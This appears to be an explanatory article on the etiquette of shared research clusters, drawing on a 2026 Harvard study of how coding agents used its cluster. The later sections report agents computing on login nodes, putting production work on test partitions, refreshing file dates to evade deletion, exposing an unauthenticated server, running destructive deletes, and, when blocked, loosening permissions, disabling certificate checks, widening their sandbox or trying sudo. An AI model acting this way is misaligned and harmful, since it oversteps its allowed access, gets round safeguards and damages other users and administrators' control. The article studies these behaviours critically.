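# Can AI agents follow the unwritten norms of shared technical infrastructure?

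## Shared computing systems and the unwritten rules of using them

A research cluster is a group of linked computers that many people use as a single system for heavy computation, such as climate simulation, genome analysis or the training of neural networks. Universities, hospitals and national laboratories run clusters because few research groups could afford the hardware alone. Everyone with an account uses the same processors, storage and network, so one person's carelessness can slow or stop other people's work. Computing centres publish rules to prevent this, and users also hold each other to expectations that nobody has fully written down.

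Some of those users now work through AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and decides its next step, usually under a person's account. Agents submitted a substantial share of the jobs on Harvard's high-performance computing (HPC) cluster in July 2026, according to *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026). Whether an agent can follow a shared system's norms depends a good deal on what those norms are and how a newcomer could learn them.

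### One job, from login to results

Suppose a doctoral student wants to train an image classifier on her university's cluster. She connects from her laptop to a login node, a shared machine where users edit files and submit work. Dozens or even hundreds of people may be on a login node at once, according to *Good Conduct on TACC's HPC Systems* (2026), from the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Users are therefore expected to keep heavy computation off it. If she started her training run there, it would compete with everyone else's editors and file transfers for memory and processor time. According to MCW RCC's *User Etiquette*, the guide to the clusters of the Medical College of Wisconsin, logins, job management and access to stored data all depend on these machines, and intensive computing can bring down any of them.

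She edits her script and compiles a library that it needs. Many centres allow compiling on the login node, though a build that uses sixteen cores can slow the node for other users. Then, if she is considerate, she tries a five-minute version of the job before the full one. She does this partly for her own sake, since centres usually charge for usage, but mistakes also affect other users. *Using shared resources responsibly*, a beginners' lesson from Carpentries Incubator, gives the example of a faulty job script that holds 1,000 cores for 24 hours and does nothing with them. A script that submits jobs automatically can repeat such an error many times.

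Next she hands the job to the scheduler, a program that queues jobs and assigns them machines, called compute nodes, for a set time. The most common scheduler is Slurm. Her script has to state how many processors (CPUs) and GPUs (the chips that do most of the computation in training neural networks) she wants, how much memory, and for how many hours. The norm is to ask for only what the job needs. Asking for too much of one resource can leave another unusable. *MLSC Cluster Etiquette*, from the Martinos Center, a brain-imaging centre in Boston, describes a node with 32 CPUs and 8 GPUs, where a fair request is at most four CPUs for each GPU. If she asks for two GPUs and all 32 CPUs "just in case", nobody can use the other six GPUs, because no CPUs are left to run them.

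Her job now waits, and its place in the queue depends partly on fairshare, a scheduling rule that lowers a group's priority as its recent use exceeds its share. According to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, Slurm ranks waiting jobs by a weighted sum of factors such as waiting time, job size and fairshare. It calculates fairshare by comparing the portion of the machine the centre promised to an account with what the account's jobs have used. Jobs from accounts below their share go first, but there is no fixed cut-off, because jobs from accounts above it still run when the machine would otherwise be idle. Past use also counts for less over time, by default with a half-life of seven days, so 1,000 processor-hours count as 500 a week later and 250 the week after that. These priorities affect only waiting jobs. Running jobs keep their nodes, so a group that submits a hundred long jobs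 on a quiet Sunday may still hold much of the cluster on Wednesday, whatever its fairshare has become.

While she waits, she will want to know whether the job has started. Repeatedly checking a system for changes is called polling, and the norm is to do little of it. Each call to `squeue`, the command that lists jobs, goes to the same central program that schedules them. SchedMD warns in the command's manual that enough simultaneous calls can slow this program down or even stop it responding, and tells users not to put such commands in loops. Chris Samuel, an administrator, explained on the Slurm users' mailing list that the program has to lock its internal records to answer such a status request, which on a large, busy system "can really damage scheduling performance" (quoted in Laehnemann, 2023, *speed / efficiency of sacct vs. scontrol*).

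The job then runs on a compute node, reading images from shared storage and writing intermediate results back. When it finishes, she inspects the output and copies it to her laptop. The norms at this stage concern the file system and the network. Users are expected to keep temporary files in the centre's designated storage area, avoid creating large numbers of small files, and not start twenty transfers at once.

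### Why many small files are worse than a few large ones

Storage norms are the hardest to guess because the person who breaks them often sees nothing unusual. *PADLL* (Macedo, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) points out that clusters reserve computing resources, such as processors and GPUs, for individual jobs but leave file system storage open to all jobs at once, and that a single job can saturate part of it.

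The part in question is the metadata service. *Lustre, Hadoop, Accumulo* (2015) describes how a parallel file system such as Lustre, which many supercomputers use, stores a file's metadata (name, permissions, timestamps) on a metadata server and its contents on storage servers. A large installation has many storage servers, and the system can spread one file's contents across several of them in stripes. To read a large file, a program first gets the stripes' locations from the metadata server, then reads from many storage servers in parallel, so adding storage servers makes the read faster. Reading a tiny file requires the same first step but returns only a few thousand bytes. Requests about a file's name, location or attributes, rather than its contents, are metadata operations, and adding storage servers doesn't speed them up.

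If the student's dataset is one tebibyte (roughly 1.1 trillion bytes) and she packs it into one-gibibyte files, her program opens 1,024 files to read it all. If she leaves the same data as separate 64-kibibyte images, the program opens 16.8 million files on every pass.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *FalconFS*, measured how file size affects read speed. They ran 2,560 client threads against four metadata servers and twelve storage nodes, with files from 4 kibibytes to 1 mebibyte. Above 256 kibibytes per file, Lustre and two other systems read at the full speed of the disks, 43 gibibytes a second. Below that size, throughput fell in proportion to file size, because the number of metadata operations had become the limit. By that proportion, 4-kibibyte files would be read at roughly a sixty-fourth of full speed, with the disks mostly idle. Deep directory trees slow access further, because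 the system has to check every directory along the path before a program can open a file, and each check may be a separate request over the network. Computers keep recent answers in memory to avoid repeating these checks, but this helps much less with training programs, which read files in random order. In another test in the paper, keeping only a tenth of the directories in memory cut throughput by about a third compared with keeping them all.

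Macedo and colleagues analysed thirty days of logs from a Lustre file system at ABCI, a Japanese supercomputer that mostly runs AI work. Its metadata service handled 200,000 operations a second on average, with bursts of up to a million. One pass over the student's loose images, counting only an open and a close for each, would add about as many operations as the whole file system handled in three minutes. Nearly half of ABCI's operations were requests for file attributes, which even listing a directory can generate. University of Bonn HPC's *Lustre best practices* advises against `ls -l` on large directories because the long listing includes file sizes, which the system has to fetch from the storage servers.

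TACC warns in *Managing I/O on TACC Resources* (2024) that when one user overwhelms the metadata server, the file system can go down for an indeterminate time and every job then running on the machine may fail. Its examples of risky activity include hundreds of simultaneous Python jobs that load common packages such as pandas and numpy. A competent programmer who had only worked on a laptop would have no reason to suspect that `import pandas` could contribute to an outage.

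People regularly get the unwritten rules of shared systems wrong. Huang and Liu (2018), in *An Innovative Tool for IO Workload Management on Supercomputers*, reproduced a log of users whom TACC had blocked, with entries such as "beating up on the /scratch filesystem", and reported that administrators had to block somebody every couple of weeks. They also noted that production systems did not strictly limit how much of the metadata server one user could take. Tools for limiting individual users have since improved, but slowly. Aguilar and Peters (2025), in *Lustre Filesystem Customer IO DOS Mitigation Using NRS Token Bucket Filters*, described how Sandia National Laboratories could throttle a single user, but they were still writing the scripts to identify which user to throttle.

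### How much of this is really unwritten

Fewer of the rules for shared computing systems are unwritten than the phrase "unwritten rules" suggests. Most centres' manuals include the rule against heavy computation on login nodes. TACC's version reads: "Do not run jobs or perform intensive computational activity on the login nodes". Tübingen ML Cloud's *Community Rules* (2024) calls computing there "an express route to a complete ML Cloud account suspension". A user or agent that trains a model on either centre's login node has broken a published rule.

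It helps to keep three terms apart:

- A *written rule* is an expectation that someone has stated in a policy, manual or instruction, whether or not anything enforces it.
- An *enforced limit* is a restriction that the system applies by itself, such as a storage quota or the automatic killing of a process.
- A *tacit norm* is an expectation that users of a shared system hold each other to, and of which at least part (the threshold, the scope or the exceptions) is missing from any text.

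The limits a cluster enforces can be looser than its rules. MCW RCC's clusters in Wisconsin throttle any user who reaches 4 cores or 20 gigabytes of memory on a login node, but the rule is that any command needing more than one core belongs in a job. MCW RCC says the 4-core cap is a safety mechanism and "not an approval to run a small computational workflow". A process using three cores therefore breaks the rule without being throttled. Agents do much of their work by trying things and seeing what fails, and an agent that learned the norms this way would wrongly conclude that using three cores is allowed.

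Written guidance most often omits exact thresholds. TACC considers a few hundred files in one directory "probably fine" and tens of thousands "almost certainly too many", which leaves five thousand to the reader's judgement. It asks users to poll every few minutes instead of several times a second, while SchedMD gives no polling interval. David Laehnemann, who was working on status checks for the workflow program Snakemake, asked the Slurm mailing list for one and suggested 30 seconds as a compromise. Ward Poelmans replied, as quoted in Andrus (2023), *speed / efficiency of sacct vs. scontrol*, that this would overload the scheduler for tens of thousands of jobs and that administrators usually recommend five minutes. That is ten times the interval suggested by Laehnemann, a careful developer asking in good faith. Andrus himself compared frequent polling to children asking "Are we there yet?"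 on a car journey.

Computing centres differ on what users may do on a login node. TACC permits compiling within reason, and Tübingen ML Cloud allows "compiling basic code". Martinos Center staff kill any "big compilations" they find. University of Arizona HPC's *Standard Practices* describes login nodes as places to manage files, not to run or compile code. Virginia Tech ARC lists running any Python code or creating a virtual environment (a private folder of Python packages) as inappropriate use, while University of Iowa's *Login Node Usage* accepts small interactive work if it needs few resources. A language model has probably seen many such guides in training, but the general lesson from them, that light use is fine, is wrong at the strict centres.

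A Carpentries Incubator lesson teaches beginners that they can check what is running on the login node and, if it is fairly idle, use it for a task that would otherwise be out of place. Other guides don't make this exception, and someone who followed the advice at a centre with a flat ban could lose their account. The lesson also tells beginners to ask the system administrator if in doubt, which is advice that applies at more centres.

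Yielding to other users is the norm that a manual is least able to settle. The Martinos Center comes closest to writing it down. Its users may take GPUs freely when the cluster is quiet, but should limit themselves to about six to eight at peak times and end jobs that are "not crucial" if the cluster fills up. They should not run anything substantial while they are unable to read email. Slurm has a "nice" value that lets ordinary users lower the priority of their own waiting jobs but never raise it. Users still have to judge for themselves which jobs are crucial and whether a colleague's deadline matters more than their own. *Recommendations on using the shell on shared HPC systems* (2026) makes the general point that a scheduler manages the compute nodes and quotas manage disk space, but other parts are "(almost) left to the sense of the users".

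| Norm | Reason | Written part | Tacit part | Usual sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep heavy computation off the login node | Everyone connected shares its memory and processors | Explicit ban at TACC, Tübingen ML Cloud and many others | What counts as heavy; whether compiling or a quick test counts | Throttling or killing of the process; account suspension |
| Poll the scheduler sparingly | Status requests slow the program that schedules jobs | No loops (SchedMD); every few minutes (TACC) | The right interval for this cluster and this number of jobs | Rate limits on some commands; a message from an administrator |
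| Spare the metadata server | One job can slow or stop the file system for all | Avoid many small files and repeated opening and closing | How many is too many; what software libraries do out of sight | Cancelled jobs; loss of access to the queues |
| Request only what the job needs | Idle reservations block other people | Stated in most guides, sometimes with a ratio of CPUs to GPUs | How much safety margin is reasonable | Lower fairshare priority; cancellation of idle jobs at MCW RCC |
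| Test small before scaling up | An error repeated over many jobs wastes whole nodes | Try 2 nodes before 20 (TACC) | How much testing is enough | The wasted hours come out of the user's allocation |
| Yield when others are waiting | Running jobs keep their nodes however long the queue | 6–8 GPUs at peak (Martinos Center); elsewhere often nothing | When the cluster is "busy"; which jobs can stop; whose need is greater | A polite email from another user |

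### How people learn the norms

If the manuals leave out so much, most users must be learning it somewhere else. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, norms are rules that people prefer to follow if they have certain expectations about others. These expectations are empirical, about what other people do, and normative, about what other people think one ought to do. A new doctoral student picks up both without much effort. She sees her labmates cut back their jobs in the week before a conference deadline, and she hears them criticise someone who did not.

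Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won a Nobel prize for work on shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, studied what happens when people who share a resource have no contact with each other. *Beyond Markets and States* (2010) reviews laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous people took too much from a common pool. Letting them talk reduced the overuse, even though nothing they agreed was binding. Her field studies also pointed to monitoring. The principles in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* include monitors who are users or answer to them, and sanctions that start mild and grow with the seriousness of the offence.

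Clusters have similar arrangements. Users can list each other's jobs, and the Martinos Center encourages them to write politely to a colleague who seems to have forgotten a session or blocked GPUs by accident. George Mason University ORC's *Running Jobs on Hopper HeadNodes* describes graduated penalties for repeated overuse of the login nodes. If each violation comes within three hours of the previous one, the cut to the user's quota lasts two hours at the third violation and has no time limit after that.

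Arbiter, the program behind those penalties, was designed at the University of Utah to teach users as well as punish them. Gardner, Migacz and Haymore, in *Arbiter* (2019), trace misuse of login nodes to new users who do not know the policies and users who are trying to get round the queue. Arbiter tracks each person's memory and processor use, slows down anyone who stays above a threshold for long enough, and emails them a chart of what they ran and an explanation of what the centre expects. It leaves compilers and transfer tools out of the processor count so that legitimate work does not trigger a penalty. The load on the login nodes fell after Arbiter was introduced, although Gardner and colleagues thought it too early to quantify the effect. Arbiter throttled users at Utah 10.7 times a day on average, so a single lapse by an agent would not be remarkable by itself.

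Learning from colleagues can also go wrong. *RSH 013 internal*, a set of notes for a discussion of cluster etiquette, observes that users inherit many job scripts from colleagues and never validate them, so a wasteful request can pass from one cohort of students to the next. Still, users learn much of the etiquette through these channels, and an agent has weak access to most of them. A warning email or a colleague's annoyed message goes to the account holder, whom TACC already holds responsible for whatever an AI tool launches. Unless someone passes the lesson on or the agent can store it, the agent's next session may start without it.

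Any case of an agent misbehaving on a shared system raises three questions. The first is whether the agent knew the norm, from training, its instructions or something it read on the system, or had to guess a threshold that was not in any text it could reach. The second is whether an agent that knew the norm acted on it. An agent that trains a model on a login node after reading the ban has broken a rule it knew, while one that polls every 30 seconds because it could not find out that the administrators wanted five minutes has guessed wrong. The third is what would have changed the outcome. Stating the threshold in the manual would help an agent that had to guess. It would probably do little for one that knew the rule and broke it anyway, where an enforced limit or a person watching seems more likely to work.

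## What agents did on Harvard's research cluster in July 2026

The most detailed figures on how agents use a shared cluster come from Harvard. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (September 2026), Zheng and colleagues analysed logs of 1,611 users and about 7.1 million jobs from 7 July to 1 August 2026. Faculty of Arts and Sciences Research Computing (FASRC) runs the university's research clusters. The largest, Cannon, had more than 1,600 compute nodes a month before the logging began, according to the slides for FASRC's *New Users Training* (2026).

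Zheng and colleagues report that agents put much more load on the scheduler and the file system than people do, and that agents break the cluster's rules. They give numbers for the load, although it's hard to tell how much of it the agents themselves cause. Their evidence of rule-breaking is mostly a list of things they saw.

### How the study told agents from people

The researchers sampled the processes running on the login nodes and sorted the activity into agent and human by tracing each process back through its parent processes. On Linux, a command such as `grep` looks much the same whoever started it, but an agent's `grep` traces back to a harness such as Claude Code or Codex, while a person's traces back to the shell where she typed it.

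Sampling on login nodes misses some agents. Slides that FASRC (2026) prepared in May show users of OpenAI's programming library moving to a compute node before they install it. Someone who did the same with a coding agent would leave few of its commands on the login nodes, and the researchers might count that person among the humans. The sample therefore probably overrepresents people who started their agents on a login node, where one of the main rule violations also takes place.

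According to the paper's abstract, 55.8% of job submissions came from "users running coding agents". Read literally, that includes jobs these users typed in by hand and jobs from scripts they wrote years before they had an agent, so the agents' own share could be much lower. The scheduler's records alone don't show which jobs agents submitted. The sample record in FASRC's *Running Jobs* lists the account, the submission command, and the login node and session the job came from, but has no field for whether a person or an agent ran the command. Matching session numbers to the process samples might give a count of the jobs agents submitted.

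In the job shares, "agent" probably means a person who uses an agent, but in the figures on individual commands it seems to mean a command that an agent ran. Text editors such as `vim` appear 0.02 times per 100 job submissions in the agent column and 3.5 times in the human column. Agents have little use for an interactive editor, but the people who run them surely open one now and then, so the agent figure would probably be higher if it included those people's own commands.

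### A fifth of the users and more than half of the jobs

| | Users running agents | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 19.5% (about 314 people) | 80.5% (about 1,297) |
| Share of jobs | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Share of CPU core-hours | 29.1% | 70.9% |
| Share of GPU-hours | 42.7% | 57.3% |
| Average jobs per person | about 12,600 | about 2,400 |
| Commands per minute | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
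| Scheduler queries per job | 3.18 | 1.87 |

The numbers of people and the jobs per person are calculated from the study's totals. Those totals also imply that a user with an agent submitted about five times as many jobs as one without, but that each job used about a third as many core-hours. This fits the paper's description of agents working by trial and error, repeatedly changing the code, running something small and reading the result.

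Giving someone an agent doesn't necessarily multiply their jobs by five. People chose for themselves whether to use one, and those who did may already have been the cluster's busiest users. Use of shared machines is usually very uneven, so it wouldn't be surprising if a fifth of Harvard's users had submitted 56% of the jobs before coding agents existed. A few people can also change the total substantially. FASRC allows job arrays (single submissions that create many near-identical jobs) of up to 10,000 jobs each, and forty full arrays would make up more than 5% of all the jobs in the study. The natural test would be to compare the same people before and after they started using agents, but 26 days of logs are too short for much of that.

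The command rate is better evidence of how agents themselves behave. Agents ran 3.53 commands a minute, or one every 17 seconds, while people ran one every six minutes. This behavior isn't specific to the cluster. *TraceLab* (2026) collected about 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex over roughly eight months, and found that an agent made 10.8 tool calls on average to complete one task.

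None of this necessarily breaks a norm. FASRC's slides ask users to wait half a second to one second between commands that submit jobs or look up their records. An agent that runs a command every 17 seconds is well within that guideline, at least on average. FASRC also allows each user up to 10,100 waiting or running jobs, a limit the scheduler enforces.

Fairshare already addresses much of the remaining concern. At Harvard, each lab shares one score with a half-life of three days, so a student whose agent uses many GPU-hours lowers the priority of her labmates' jobs as well as her own. Her labmates may well be annoyed, but other labs have some protection. A large share of the jobs or GPU-hours isn't a breach by itself.

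The 10.3% cancellation rate is consistent with both considerate and careless use of the cluster. If an agent notices after two minutes that its script is broken, cancelling the job frees the nodes for somebody else. The study also found that agents corrected a job's memory request after a failure much more reliably than people did. But an agent that submits carelessly and cancels often gives the scheduler more work. The rate is also hard to interpret because one cancelled array can count as thousands of cancelled jobs.

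Scheduler queries come closer to a breach. Agent users made 1.7 times as many queries per job as other users, and among heavy users the ratio reached 14. FASRC's guide says users can chain jobs by repeatedly checking whether the first has finished, but that this is much less efficient than telling Slurm to start the second job when the first succeeds. This is advice, so ignoring it doesn't break a rule. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the cluster could notify agents when a job's state changes. *Diamond Agent* (2026) describes a system based on the same idea, in which the agent stops while a job runs and resumes after an event such as the job's completion.

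Agent campaigns also ran through nights and weekends. This is arguably considerate when nodes would otherwise sit idle, but nobody may be watching the agents at those hours. In its policy on AI agents, FASRC tells account holders to monitor their sessions actively and not to run several agents unmonitored, so an account holder can break the policy even if the agent does nothing wrong.

The study provides less evidence on the norm of requesting only what a job needs. It found that 44% of the jobs it examined made little use of either the computing power or the memory of their GPUs, but that figure combines agents and people, so it doesn't show whether agents over-request more often than people do.

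### Why agents generate so many file requests

Per user, agents walked directory trees 7.9 times as often as people did and ran 6.7 times as many recursive searches. A tree walk is a command, such as `find` or `du`, that visits every folder below a starting point. A recursive search, such as `grep -r` or `rg`, also opens the files it finds and searches them for text.

Zheng and colleagues trace this to the way language models take in information. A model can only hold a limited amount of text at once, so an agent often can't load a 10,000-line file whole. It reads the file in slices, using a new command to open the file again for each one. At 200 lines a slice, that takes fifty commands. The agent also starts out knowing little about the project, unlike a student who has worked in the same folder for two years, so it explores broadly to find the relevant files and avoid missing one that the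 code depends on.

The paper's counts of individual tools show the same pattern. For every 100 job submissions, agents ran `head`, which prints the top of a file, 176.2 times, while people ran it 4.4 times. Agents ran `sed`, which can print or edit chosen lines, 79.7 times, compared with 0.81 for people. Across all the file-reading and file-editing tools on the paper's list, agents made 28 times as many calls as people.

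The factor of 28 is weaker evidence than it looks. A person who reads a file in `vim` for an hour makes one call, while an agent that reads the same file in fifty slices makes fifty. People who edit in a graphical program such as VS Code don't appear on the list. The agent's fifty calls still put some load on the file system, but the number of calls doesn't measure how much.

Dividing by job submissions causes more trouble. A person might look at 20 files and then submit an array of 10,000 jobs, while an agent looks at 20 files and submits ten jobs one by one. If every job counts as a submission, the person makes 0.2 calls per 100 submissions and the agent makes 200, a thousandfold difference even though they read the same amount.

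The paper probably uses "job submissions" to mean submission commands rather than jobs. Agent users had about 4 million jobs. If the paper counted those, 432.7 file calls per 100 jobs would come to 17 million calls, or about 2,100 per person per day. At 3.53 commands a minute, each of the 314 people would have needed an agent running file commands for ten hours every day, which seems too high. Counting submission commands instead would remove the worst of the distortion from job arrays. The figures per user, 7.9 and 6.7, don't depend on which was counted and are safer to quote.

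These comparisons are still between different people. *PRISM* (2026) examined storage used for AI research and found that most operations on one shared file server were metadata operations, a much larger share than is typical for HPC. Harvard's agent users accounted for 42.7% of the GPU-hours, which suggests that many of them train or run neural networks. Some of their file habits could come from that work rather than from the agent.

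### One search over a million files

A rough calculation shows when a recursive search becomes a problem for other people. Suppose a user asks her agent where the learning rate is set, and the agent runs `grep -r learning_rate .` at the top of her project folder. The folder holds a million files, most of them images, in at least 1,000 directories, because she has followed FASRC's advice to keep at most 1,000 files in each.

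1. Listing the directories takes perhaps 10,000 requests, which is too few to matter.
2. For each file, the search has to look up the name, fetch the attributes, open the file and close it. That makes 4 million metadata operations.
3. It also has to read at least one piece of each file, which adds a million reads.

How long this takes depends on the storage system. Two figures here are assumed, not measured at Harvard: each request takes 0.2 milliseconds to travel to the server and back, and the server can answer a million metadata operations a second. The second figure is generous. Macedo and colleagues saw bursts of that size on the Japanese supercomputer ABCI, and *Building py-kvcache* (2026) measured 1.17 million lookups a second across a million files on fast solid-state drives.

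A plain `grep` handles one file at a time, so its 5 million requests take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and use 0.4% of the server's capacity throughout. Nobody else would notice. The main drawback is the user's wait for an answer that was in `config.yaml`.

If the agent instead uses `rg`, which searches many files in parallel, it can run sixteen searches at once and finish the job in about a minute, but it uses 6.4% of the server's capacity for that minute. Sixteen agents doing this at once would saturate the server. If the server could handle only 100,000 operations a second, two agents would saturate it.

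The effect is somewhat weaker on real systems. A second search over the same files may take less work, because some of the answers are still in memory. FASRC's temporary storage also runs on a commercial system called VAST, whose limits may be very different from the ones assumed here. But agents often repeat searches, and if one is cut off after two minutes and the agent tries again with a different word, the new search starts over from the first file.

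A more considerate search would cover only the folder with the source code, say 500 files, and need about 2,000 metadata operations. The student would do this without thinking, because she knows the rest is images. The agent doesn't know that yet, and walking the full tree to find out would take a million or more requests. Listing only the top level of the tree first would usually be enough.

FASRC's slides include a page of "customs and responsibilities" that covers how many files to keep in a directory and where to do heavy reading and writing, but not how widely to search. An agent could follow everything on that page and still run this command. Avoiding broad searches is the best example of a tacit norm in the Harvard study, because the harm depends on the size of the folder, the type of storage and what everyone else is doing at the time, and a newcomer can see at most the first two.

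Rate limits aren't an easy fix either. According to the paper, a limit low enough to stop a storm of requests could also throttle a legitimate parallel job.

### The rules that agents broke

Zheng and colleagues describe agents ignoring cluster policies and getting round restrictions in order to finish their tasks. They report that agents

- ran computations directly on login nodes
- put production work on partitions (groups of nodes with their own queue) meant for testing
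- used `/dev/shm`, a storage area held in a machine's memory, as scratch space for temporary files
- refreshed the dates on large numbers of files so that the automatic cleanup would not delete them
- started a server that exposed the cluster to the public internet without a password.

The paper establishes that these things happened on a real cluster, but it doesn't count them, so it gives no violation rate for agents. Its sentence about refreshing file dates would be the same whether one agent did it once or fifty agents did it every night. The paper also doesn't compare agents with people, who do all of these things too and whose behavior led administrators to write the rules. It therefore gives no reason to think agents break the rules more or less often than people do.

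Written rules prohibited three of the five before the study began. The June slides for new users include "Don't run anything on the login nodes", "No production work on test partitions", and an instruction not to touch files on the shared scratch storage. These are therefore not unwritten norms, although two of them have unwritten limits.

#### Computing on the login node

The cluster's users are given several versions of the login-node rule, some stricter than others. The slides forbid running anything on them. FASRC's *Command line access with Terminal (login nodes)* allows "basic terminals, editors, etc." and requires everything else to run as a job. The policy on AI agents asks users to "limit the number of agents on login nodes", which permits some. FASRC's *Cluster Computing*, an index of its documentation, dates that policy to 8 July 2026, one day after the logging started. The Kempner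 Institute, a Harvard centre for AI research whose members use the cluster, has a stricter rule. Its *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* tells people never to run an agent on a login node.

The enforced limits are looser than most of these texts. FASRC restricts each login session to one core and 8 gigabytes of memory, and each user to five sessions, so one person could keep five cores busy around the clock without exceeding them. *Diamond Agent* warns that even an agent that looks idle burdens a login node, because it needs processes that stay alive to talk to the model. At Harvard, the median age of agent processes was 7.5 days, compared with 3.6 days for human ones. Sampling is far more likely to include a process that runs for a week than one that runs for a minute, so both medians probably overstate how long a typical session lasts.

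The same agent, with the same knowledge, can follow or break the rule against computing on login nodes depending on where the user starts it. If she starts Claude Code on a login node, every `python test.py` the agent runs will execute there unless the agent deliberately sends it elsewhere. If she first asks the scheduler for a compute node and starts Claude Code inside that job, the same command is within the rules.

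#### Production work on test partitions

FASRC's main test partition is a small group of nodes for trying out code. Each user can have at most five jobs there, using up to 112 cores, for at most twelve hours. The scheduler enforces these limits, but it can't distinguish a test from a production run. Five three-hour runs with different settings could be a check that the code works or the experiment itself, depending on what the user plans to do with the results.

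For any person or agent who wants results quickly, the incentives all favor misusing the test partitions. According to FASRC's guide, these partitions give immediate access, and jobs there don't count against fairshare. The benefit is largest on the GPU test partition, since GPUs normally use up fairshare 200 to 500 times as fast as CPUs, according to the slides. Zheng and colleagues see the same danger in their own proposal to give short trial jobs priority, since an agent could label production work as a trial.

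Official advice may add to the problem. The Kempner handbook's instructions for keeping agents off the login node are to start them in a job on the test partition, and FASRC's slides from May give similar instructions for OpenAI's library. An agent started there runs its commands there by default. If it launches a four-hour analysis in its own session instead of submitting a separate job, production work runs on a test partition because the user followed the instructions. The study doesn't report how many of its cases began this way.

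#### Refreshing file dates

Changing file dates to avoid deletion is the clearest breach on the list. According to FASRC's *Scratch*, each lab gets 50 terabytes of temporary storage, and the system deletes files older than 90 days. The `touch` command can make an old file look new by setting its date to the present. FASRC calls using it to avoid deletion "an abuse of the filesystem" and threatens administrative action.

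The slides leave out one exception, which lets users change file dates when they first put data on the scratch storage. FASRC even recommends this for unpacking archives, because the files inside often carry dates from years ago and the next cleanup would otherwise delete them. So a burst of `touch` commands can be legitimate when the data has just arrived but an abuse 80 days later. The researchers describe the bursts they saw as attempts to prevent cleanup, which would make them an abuse.

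The temptation will grow when FASRC starts limiting files to 60 days at its maintenance on 7 December 2026, a change announced in *Scratch and netscratch*.

#### Temporary files in memory

The case against using `/dev/shm` is much weaker. Files there are held in the machine's memory, so reading and writing them is very fast and puts no load on the shared file system. *Guidelines for Choosing File Storage and I/O*, from Michigan State University's computing centre (ICER), presents it as an ordinary choice and lists it as the fastest storage location on a node. *RAM disk (tmpfs)*, from the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich, describes it as available to every job if the user adds the space to the job's memory request.

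The files can use up memory that programs need. NERSC, the main computing centre of the US Department of Energy's Office of Science, warns that this can kill a user's processes or crash the whole node, though it also suggests the technique for very small files.

Storing files in `/dev/shm` may not belong on a list of violations. An agent that puts 8 gigabytes of small files there on a compute node, in a job that has requested the memory, is being considerate, though doing so on a login node takes memory from everyone who is connected. The paper doesn't separate these situations, and the customs in FASRC's June slides don't mention `/dev/shm`.

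### Deleted files and killed processes

The study does give numbers for one group of risky commands.

| Command | Agents | People | Uses per user who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -f` (delete without asking) | 23,655 uses by 235 users | 5,458 uses by 306 users | 100.7 against 17.8 |
| Killing a process | 5,612 uses by 140 users | 24 uses by 8 users | 40.1 against 3.0 |
| `git reset --hard` or `git clean -fd` (discard changes or untracked files) | 1,726 uses by 209 users | 141 uses by 31 users | 8.3 against 4.5 |

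The gap for killed processes is the largest and the least reliable. The human average comes from eight people and 24 events, so one user with a stuck program could have changed it noticeably.

The method also probably missed most of the people who killed a process, since eight in nearly four weeks seems too few for a cluster of this size. When a person types `kill` at the prompt, the shell usually carries out the command itself and starts no new process for a sampler to record. Many people just press Ctrl-C. An agent typically passes its command as text to a new shell, and that text appears in the list of processes. If the researchers relied on that list, they would have caught agents' kills far more often than people's.

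Killing a process usually isn't an offence against the cluster's other users either. Linux lets an ordinary account stop only its own processes, so these agents were generally ending work that belonged to the user whose account they ran under. That could still do her serious harm, for example if the process was a three-day run in another window.

Programs also routinely create and delete temporary files, and FASRC asks users to delete their leftover files from a node's local disk when a job ends. Some of those 23,655 uses of `rm -f` may have been appropriate cleanup.

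Agents sometimes delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, using a command of the form `rm -rf $VAR/`. In 3.5% of cases the variable was empty, which turns the command into an instruction to delete everything on the file system. This is worrying even without a human comparison. The standard Linux version of `rm` blocks that exact command, and file permissions protect most data belonging to other people. But `rm` would not block a slightly different command, such as one ending in `/*`, and labs often share folders in which every member can delete files.

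The researchers also saw agents weaken safeguards when something blocked them. After a permission error, an agent might let everyone on the system edit a file, stop checking a website's security certificate, or widen the sandbox meant to contain it. Some agents retried a failed command with `sudo`, which asks for administrator rights. FASRC never grants those rights to users, so these attempts presumably failed. The other shortcuts can succeed, and they leave the system less secure for the next user. The paper doesn't count these incidents. It reports 127 exposed API keys (the passwords that programs use for online services) in three weeks, but doesn't separate those exposed by agents from those exposed by people.

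### Whether the agents knew the rules

Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents "optimize aggressively for task completion". That may be right, but the logs record only which commands ran. They don't show why an agent ran them, whether it had read FASRC's customs, or what its user had asked for.

Refreshed file dates are the best evidence that the agent or its user knew the cluster deletes old files, because nobody updates the dates on thousands of files by accident. The FASRC page that explains the deletion also forbids refreshing dates to avoid it, so an agent that learned about the cleanup there had very probably read the prohibition too. But the user may have told the agent only that files are deleted after 90 days and that hers must not be. In that case the agent might never have seen the rule, and she would bear a good part of the responsibility. Either way, FASRC's policy makes the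 account holder responsible for whatever the agent does.

An agent had plenty of chances to learn that it shouldn't run computations on login nodes. Many manuals state this rule, and Harvard's login nodes have names like `boslogin07`, which an agent can look up with one short command. It couldn't easily have known how strict FASRC is about small computations, because FASRC's own pages disagree. An agent that ran a ten-second test there may therefore have reasonably guessed that this was allowed, but one that trained a model there for six hours can't have had the same excuse. The paper's phrase "computation running directly on login nodes" covers both cases.

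A test partition's name indicates its purpose, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why an agent would send a month's production work there. But to judge whether a borderline job belongs there, the agent would need to know how its user planned to use the output.

An agent may know that large searches strain shared storage but have no way to tell that a particular folder holds a million files until it starts searching.

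Better evidence may already exist in session transcripts. Claude Code and Codex record their conversations and commands by default, and *TraceLab* used such records to study 4,300 sessions. On Harvard's cluster, Claude Code keeps its conversations in the user's home directory. With the users' consent, researchers could match those transcripts to the process samples and check whether an agent had opened the page on scratch storage before it ran `touch`, and whether anyone had asked it to run the command.

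## A ten-week research run with a ban on login-node training

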